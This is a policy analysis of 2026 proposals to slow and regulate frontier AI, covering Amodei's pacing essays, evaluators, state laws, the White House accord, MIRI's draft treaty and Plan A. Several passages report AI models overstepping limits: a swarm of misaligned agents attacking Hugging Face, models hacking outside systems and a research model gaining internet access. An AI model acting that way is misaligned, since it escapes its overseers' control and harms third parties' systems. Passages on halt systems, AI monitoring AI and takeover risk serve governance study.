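Amodei had already proposed mandatory rules in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that asking companies only for transparency had made sense while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, but that the dangers had now arrived. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models as it regulates aeroplanes. A qualified outside tester would check any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private firm that the government authorises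 and inspects. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release.

This plan specifies who must act, what is checked and what happens if the check fails, so anyone could have asked a legislator for it in September. Its main gap is that it would control only the release of a model, as would Tegmark's "FDA for AI".

By 12 September, Amodei no longer thought testing was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its own successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is a personal estimate, but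 it leaves little time for his own proposals, since Congress, as he wrote in June, can take several years to act.

He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders, such as METR, roughly the access that employees have. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
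- **Democratic coordination:** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
- **Global coordination:** The United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify it.

Amodei said that pacing meant giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they had done so. He said it did not mean halting training.

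He also had an answer to Landau-Taylor's complaint that nobody can explain what a delay is for. He wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to misbehave in interesting ways, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for slowing down now, but a weaker one against a pause in 2023, because the people who wanted that pause also wanted time to set up regulators and write safety protocols, and both would have been useful by 2026.

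### Evaluators with desks but no power

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Without that threat, he argued, the company eventually captures the people who monitor it.

Karpf's argument is partly about money. He keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns the same as the staff will probably owe that salary to people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the situation to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also cites the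 writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Amodei mostly agrees about the law. He called on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and Anthropic's voluntary commitment was meant to come first. Evaluators can also uncover facts without legal power. METR had none over OpenAI when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, but it still established that the attack was far larger than outsiders had assumed.

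But OpenAI could have refused METR access, and METR could not have made OpenAI change anything afterwards. Karpf's objection therefore applies mostly to what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. A law could address much of the objection by guaranteeing evaluators access for a fixed term and paying them from a levy on the companies, so that no company could choose, dismiss or reward its own evaluator.

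### The five principles of November

On 30 November Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which contains what he called an early outline of possible legislation and a list of steps Anthropic was taking on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, says the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table separates what Amodei wants Congress to require from what Anthropic already does.

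| Principle | What Congress would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use | Has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
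| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outsiders employee-like access | Has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Speed limit | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing | The government blocks models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |

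The government could now intervene before release, which is the important change since June. Officials could stop a company from training a dangerous model or using one in its own research, which closes the gap in the earlier plan.

The hard part is deciding when to use this power. Amodei would let the government block anything that poses an "unacceptable risk to the public", under a well-defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable, because the science of risk assessment isn't good enough to settle them. He would still rather have a fallible government make those calls than let companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities. For pacing, he would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, since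 an auditor can count chip-hours but has no agreed way to measure whether safety has kept up with capability.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the five principles rest on a theory that good engineering and management, plus moderate caution, can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. He thinks Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Under this strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", Anthropic builds frontier models carefully, and its rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. As Amodei admits, this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

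Mowshowitz accepts that ordinary safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He does not expect them to be enough for a superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals that copy Anthropic will reach the same inadequate standards faster. Amodei replies that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

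Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and, as Lifland reads him, that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Lifland doubts that any domestic law could do this alone, because he thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

The speed limit is the most original of the five principles, and it is also the easiest to put into numbers. A waiting period makes researchers keep using an older AI model in their work. Suppose a new model would let a company do research s times as fast as the old one. In a wait of w days, the company does w days of work at the old speed. The new model would have done that work in w/s days, so the wait costs

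w − w/s = w(1 − 1/s) days.

| Length of wait | Delay if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | Delay if it makes research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The delay is always shorter than the wait, because research continues during the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) multiplied 14 days by six generations of models and got 84 extra days before a catastrophe, which he found so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. His estimate is generous because it assumes no progress during the waits. The formula gives 28 days for six models that each speed up research by 50%.

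Lifland's more detailed model produces similar numbers. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout a rapid take-off, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

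Lifland also generously assumed that the legal wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Ten improvements of 5% each would make a model 63% better, but a company could argue that no single one was significant. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare each model with the last one that completed a full wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

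The 14-day wait has benefits beyond the delay itself. Parekh notes that Anthropic's safety and security staff can use a new model during that time, while the people working on capabilities cannot. Safety research therefore briefly has the better tool. Lifland also thinks it is useful for a company to practise the technique before it needs a longer wait.

Häggström's moral objection is harder to answer with arithmetic. He says that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it, whereas Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing development is infeasible and also undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The table shows how much time a company might lose if it adopted the longer wait alone. A 90-day wait would delay each model by 30 days, which adds up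 to three months after three models. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That explains why Anthropic chose 14 days, but it would not persuade someone who thinks the race itself will kill people.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done themselves

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, are now following. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic will use the six-week delay, which no incident forced, to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied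 by January.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose customers to a rival that releases a better model in the meantime, and the world may still gain almost no time. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

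OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. Axios reported in July that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

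OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes the company made afterwards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off the output of any job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

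No government could stop a model in 35 seconds. But somebody at OpenAI has to give the order, and the company also judges its own safety cases. On 29 September, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Forlini had wanted this kind of evidence from Coxon less than three weeks earlier. It suggests that a fast halt system does little good if executives don't want to use it.

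### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies can also reverse voluntary steps. In 2023 Anthropic made a unilateral commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It dropped this commitment when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. OpenAI changed its safety framework in April 2025 to let itself relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

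Anthropic defended its position by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce its decision publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Both arguments have some merit, but each amounts to saying that the company will hold back only if its rivals do. A player in the last section's assurance game would take the same position, which is a reason to adopt a rule that binds all the companies.

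The steps Anthropic announced in November are equally easy to reverse. According to Parekh, Amodei described them as experiments and said he hoped to formalise them over time. He deserves credit for not presenting them as permanent. A sceptic would still ask what Anthropic would do in January if it was dissatisfied with its safety work and OpenAI had just released a much better model.

### Self-policing at the White House

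The federal government has so far relied on voluntary requests, such as the one that delayed GPT-5.6. On 29 September the White House added a written promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and try to keep the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor will check them again. An independent committee of the board will receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards.

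The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The case for the accord is its speed and coverage. Within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, companies that rarely agree, including Meta and xAI, had accepted outside audits in principle. Congress could not have passed a law in that time. But none of the four layers gives anyone outside a company the power to stop it, and the accord doesn't mention slowing down, so a company could pass every audit and still automate its research as fast as it liked.

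### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a bill, known as GAAIA, that is broader than those Scribner listed in September. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* singles out its section on audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, would license independent auditors, and every frontier developer would have to hire one for regular audits. The auditors would judge whether the company follows its own safety plan and whether the plan is adequate against catastrophic risks. If it isn't, they would recommend what to do instead.

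This is better than an audit of paperwork, because a company can follow a bad plan perfectly. However, the text that Transformer examined did not require a company to follow the auditor's advice. When Amodei published his outline on 30 November, the United States still had no federal law on the safety of frontier models.

Anthropic had its own bill by then, and it was poorly received. On 16 October *Politico* published details of a confidential draft that the company had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds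 that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

Anthropic said that the draft represented the policies it had advocated since June, but the draft differed in two important ways. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that posed "unacceptable risks", and he listed automated research among the dangers. The draft required an imminent risk and left automated research out of the grounds for blocking a model. A model that has just learned to do AI research without help poses no imminent risk, so the government would have had to let the company continue until one of the other dangers was close.

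The figures of $1 billion and 50 people resemble those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophes that a company must plan for. The draft uses them to limit when the government may act, so it would have been a narrower law than SB 53 despite the similar figures.

Independent evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and had 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. AI companies could have paid them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule stops a company from buying a particular answer, but an evaluator may still want the company's business again next year, which is close to what Karpf feared.

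Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill left some safety advocates "viscerally angry". They said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. The company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

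### Is Anthropic writing its own rules?

The draft is the best evidence for a charge Karpf made a month earlier. He thinks that Amodei sincerely believes what he writes, but that all of his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. The company asks the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, which would cost it little and its rivals more. Karpf also points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, and that it was not worried enough to delay going public. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it.

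Some of the November principles fit this charge badly. A company trying to protect itself would not normally ask for the government to have the power to halt its training runs, or for a waiting period more than four times as long as the one it has adopted. Small competitors, the usual victims of capture, would be exempt because the law would cover only frontier companies. Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei's statement that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Amodei added that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical, strongly agrees with both points.

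In October Anthropic was circulating a narrow bill that would have overridden some state laws. Six weeks later its chief executive published a much broader outline that would mostly leave them alone. One explanation is that the criticism changed the company's position. Another is that an essay commits the company to less than a bill does, and that its lobbyists will settle for something closer to the October bill. The next text the company gives Congress should help show which explanation is right.

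Legislators can judge Amodei's proposals without knowing his motives, because a rule that suits Anthropic can still be good. But they should write the rules themselves, with advice from people who own no shares in an AI company, and pay special attention to what the rules would stop Anthropic from doing. Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already be much more aggressive in enforcing rules and holding AI companies liable for harm.

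### The state laws

The most binding American rules come from three states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315, which lawmakers passed in 2026, adds outside audits of whether a company follows its own plan. Anthropic supported all three bills.

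The sponsors of these laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in their joint statement, which the New York State Assembly published in September. They said that much of the digital infrastructure society depends on is at risk if researchers cannot reliably keep models from going rogue.

Their own laws would do little to slow a company that wanted to take that risk. None of the three limits capabilities or automated research. In California, a company must obey its safety plan, but it can change the plan if it publishes the new version with a justification. This rule would not have prevented the weakened promises described above.

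The fines are also small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million per violation. If a company gained $100 million by launching a model early in breach of its plan, and kept the gain, it would be $99 million better off after paying the maximum fine for one violation. The fine alone would give it no financial reason to comply, even if it were certain to be caught. Embarrassment, or a lawsuit from someone the model harmed, might cost it more than the fine.

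The state laws still help with verification. Incident reports and audits give regulators facts they would otherwise learn from leaks, and a company that lies in a legally required document takes a bigger risk than one that exaggerates in a blog post.

### How the plans score on the nine criteria

The scores below are judgements based on how supporters or press reports describe each plan, assuming that Congress had passed the three federal proposals. A dash means that a plan gives nobody the legal power to stop a company, so there is no such power to limit.

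Anthropic and OpenAI get full marks for speed because executives can halt their own projects at once, but no marks for authority because nobody can force them to. No plan scores above "partly" on verification because none includes an independent check of how much compute a company uses and what for. The November principles score only "partly" on incentives because they would put American companies under the same rules but give foreign companies no reason to comply.

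The November principles meet more of the criteria than any other plan, mainly because they would let the government order a company to stop training. They are also the least finished of the federal proposals. No plan already in operation allows an outsider to stop a training run. The government has other powers, such as export controls on frontier models, but those restrict who can obtain a model and don't prevent a company from building a better one.

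| Criterion | Pacing the Frontier | Anthropic's own steps | OpenAI's own steps | White House accord | GAAIA (proposed) | Leaked Anthropic bill (proposed) | November principles (proposed) | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated harm | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observable line | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Trigger and exit | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
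| Authority to compel | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Verification | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Incentives | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Speed | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Plan for the time gained | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Limits on power | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Partly | – |

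## Could an international agreement meet the need?

Even a good American law would not stop a company in China. The conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at MIRI, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Catching up here means reaching the American frontier, which could still be well short of superintelligence. The estimates may also be too short, because Chinese companies might slow down without newer American models to learn from.

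Anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence altogether therefore needs an agreement that covers every country able to build it. MIRI has drafted a treaty that would halt progress, perhaps for decades. The AI Futures Project has proposed Plan A, which would slow progress and delay superintelligence until 2040. It has also sketched a stricter alternative, Plan S. All three depend on a deal between the United States and China.

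### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026) compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and concludes that only one avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In that response, governments would build an "off switch", meaning the ability to monitor and restrict AI development everywhere, and would then probably use it for a long halt.

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A ban based on this definition alone would have the flaw that Hernandez found in bans defined by outcome, since nobody could prove a breach in time. The draft avoids this by presuming that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to show that a developer had exceeded a limit without permission.

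| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, to retrain a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The ban starts at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which California's SB 53 applies. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already passed that limit. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

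Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and bring it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. MIRI calculates that an unmonitored cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

Better algorithms would soon undermine this arrangement. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, then after two years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in 81 days. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into more efficient AI chips. Officials would interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work. MIRI's estimate of about 5,000 technical staff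 at the leading companies makes this sound feasible, but millions more people know enough about AI to experiment at home.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement. A technical body would keep the register of chips. In an emergency it could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Each of the two governments would also carry out its own checks and receive everything the technical body learned.

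A member with credible evidence of a secret project could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. MIRI modelled this provision on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Copying that rule would remove one of the draft's most obvious weaknesses.

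A country that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, the loss of its AI hardware, sanctions, and eventually sabotage or military strikes. Countries that stayed outside could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and could face the same attacks if they tried to build a superintelligence. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

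The treaty has no end date. MIRI suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and the world had a closely monitored project to build one. The conditions are sensible, but they are only suggestions, and either government could veto a decision that they had been met.

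### Plan A: slow down and use the time

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and everyone else behaves realistically. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) describes the plan in detail. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. All new training stops for the first year, although companies can keep running the models they have. Firms that have bought more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent declare them publicly, and by the end of the year officials have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800. The second threshold is 175 times the size of the clusters MIRI wants to monitor. Inspectors from each country visit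 the other's data centres and install devices to check that nobody is training a model.

From 2030 companies resume research, but they must make almost all of it public. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both governments would raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same time and by the same amount. The governments stop raising it in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field. Large numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside sealed data centres, while AI from rival companies and countries monitors them. In 2040, officials cautiously allow progress towards superintelligence to resume.

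To deter cheating, China and the United States each build their new data centres where the other could seize them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to take the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to stop the United States from getting them. The paper calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Most other countries join in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

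Plan A's main advantage over MIRI's draft is that it specifies what people should do with the time. Its ending is more worrying, because by 2040 people have handed so many institutions and machines to AI systems that they could no longer shut everything down if they wanted to. Alexander describes aligned AI systems having the final say over nuclear weapons while elected or appointed leaders continue to make ordinary policy. If people misjudged the systems' alignment at that point, they would be unable to undo the mistake.

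Somebody also has to make that judgement, and the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A describes in detail how to make compute visible but gives no decision procedures. Suppose Chinese officials think it is safe to raise the ceiling and American officials don't. If each side has a veto, the more cautious government sets the pace for both, and the other has a growing reason to leave. Plan A needs a rule for this case more than MIRI's treaty does, because MIRI's ban stays in place even if the two governments disagree for years.

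Publishing research lets outsiders catch dangerous methods and keeps any one company from getting far ahead, but a secret project could read the same papers. The plan would steer progress towards bigger training runs and away from new algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm once it has spread. This would slow the spread of better methods to secret projects, but not stop it.

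Alexander reports that officials might fail to find 1.5% of existing chips, and that the AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million chips to China without tracing them to particular companies, and 1.5% of those is about 16,500. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 16,500 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six months and one of 10^24 in less than two days. Whether that is tolerable depends on how far ahead the legal projects are. They would be far ahead by the mid-2030s under Plan A, but no project would be far ahead under MIRI's treaty.

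Forethought warns that a collapsed deal would start a faster race, and it gives figures. While the deal held back software, the world's compute would grow by about 100 times between 2030 and 2033 and by another 100 times by 2040, for a total of about 10,000 times. A job that would keep all the world's AI chips busy for 90 days in 2030 would take 13 minutes in 2040 if engineers could spread it perfectly over the new chips. They could not, but even a hundredth of that speed-up would cut the job to less than a day.

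### Plan S, and how long a deal might last

Plan S, subtitled "Shut it all down", would stop frontier progress worldwide for at least a few years. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they could not train new ones or look for better algorithms, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside each other's projects. Plan S forbids much the same things as MIRI's treaty but is much less detailed. In the plan, governments are also expected to resume development sooner than under the treaty, possibly by switching to something like Plan A.

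Lifland, one of the six authors, prefers Plan A because he doubts that any deal would last. He estimates a 35 to 40% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or be badly weakened within five years, though he stresses that he is very unsure. If the risk stayed the same every year, a deal would have a 36 to 42% chance of surviving ten years in good condition and only a 5 to 8% chance of surviving thirty. On those numbers, governments should get as much useful safety research as they can from the early years, which means letting AI become good enough to help.

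The yearly risk may change, however. An agreement could become stronger as inspectors gain experience and companies find other ways to make money, or weaker as algorithms improve and leaders forget why their predecessors signed. The record of arms control supports both possibilities. Alexander notes that START and its successor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before expiring in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

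Plan S also has an advantage if governments are not very competent. Officials only have to keep refusing permission, while under Plan A they have to decide repeatedly whether a more capable system is safe, and one wrong approval could cause a catastrophe. People therefore have more reason to choose Plan A if they expect unusually good regulation, and more reason to choose Plan S otherwise.

Plan A has a 3 to 15% chance of being adopted by governments, according to estimates from five of its authors reported by Hamamoto. They put the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25 to 50%. Lifland estimates that an attempt at Plan A from 2029 would have a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, compared with 25% for the race, though he says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the Plan A group, told Axios in *First look* that it was still worth recommending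 what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

### The plan that failed in 1946

In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with uranium mines. The authority would license and inspect everything else. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no Security Council member could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and get rid of the ones it had, but only after the system was working.

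The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons, and then discuss controls. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the UN commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then failed in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The order of concessions, which caused trouble in the 1946 nuclear negotiations, may be easier to settle for AI. Only one country had the bomb then, so any plan had to settle who would give something up first. Today the United States and China both have advanced AI companies and neither has a superintelligence, so they could stop large training runs on the same day, as both MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose.

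The veto is as difficult a problem now as it was for Baruch. MIRI's draft gives the two most powerful members a veto over findings against themselves, which is what Baruch wanted to take away. This makes the treaty much easier for them to sign, but if either of them cheated, the council could not act and the other would have to decide alone how to respond.

### Nuclear inspectors and a secret biological programme

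The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the most encouraging precedent. Its inspectors monitor more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that MIRI quotes. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of the weapons also helped limit their spread, but inspections gave countries some assurance that their neighbours were not secretly building a bomb.

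The inspectors also missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, even though it ran partly at the same site where they regularly checked declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency gained broader powers to look for undeclared work. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later, and tested a bomb in 2006.

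Nine countries have nuclear weapons. That is a good result compared with 25, and the world has survived it so far. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, though, a treaty that let even one country build it would be a total failure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five countries that already had the bomb keep it and asked everyone else to hold back, whereas an AI treaty has to restrain the leaders first. START is a closer precedent because it restrained the two largest nuclear powers. According to MIRI's draft, the United States and Russia each had to phase out more than 4,000 warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years.

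The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows how badly a ban can fail without inspectors. Its members promised never to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but set up no system for checking compliance. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, using a civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover.

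In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Tens of thousands of people had worked in it. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the text in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would reveal companies' secrets without catching violators.

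This history is a reason to doubt that somebody will always talk. The Soviet government made it dangerous to leave or speak out, and a modern state could do the same to AI researchers. MIRI's draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would help those who could get out.

MIRI's treaty resembles both precedents. Large data centres are like nuclear plants because they are expensive, need a lot of power and depend on equipment from a few suppliers. Research on algorithms is more like biology. A small team can do it in an ordinary building, and the same work may have harmless uses. The limits on compute could therefore work fairly well while the research ban failed without anyone detecting it, and each year of hidden progress would make the limits on compute less useful.

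### Would the United States and China sign?

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* opens its list of criticisms with the objections that America would never agree to the plan and that China would never agree either. The usual reason is that each government would expect the other to hide a project.

Both proposals rely on inspections because they assume that the parties will distrust each other. Alexander adds that a verified tie should appeal to China because China is currently behind. For the same reason, the deal is less appealing to the United States, and MIRI's researchers concede that their treaty would give up the American lead. To accept it, an American president would need to believe that the lead is worth less than it seems, either because a superintelligence would escape its owner's control or because China would catch up anyway.

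Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the treaty to a defensive military alliance and points out that former enemies have joined forces against urgent shared threats. The wartime alliance of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union is only partly reassuring as an example. Those countries were fighting an enemy that everyone could see, and within a year of its defeat they were unable to agree on how to control atomic energy.

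Many people do not see AI as an enemy. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to start. He describes a gulf between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't. Inspections can assure a government that its rival has stopped, but they can't settle this disagreement or give a government that thinks the danger is imaginary a reason to stop.

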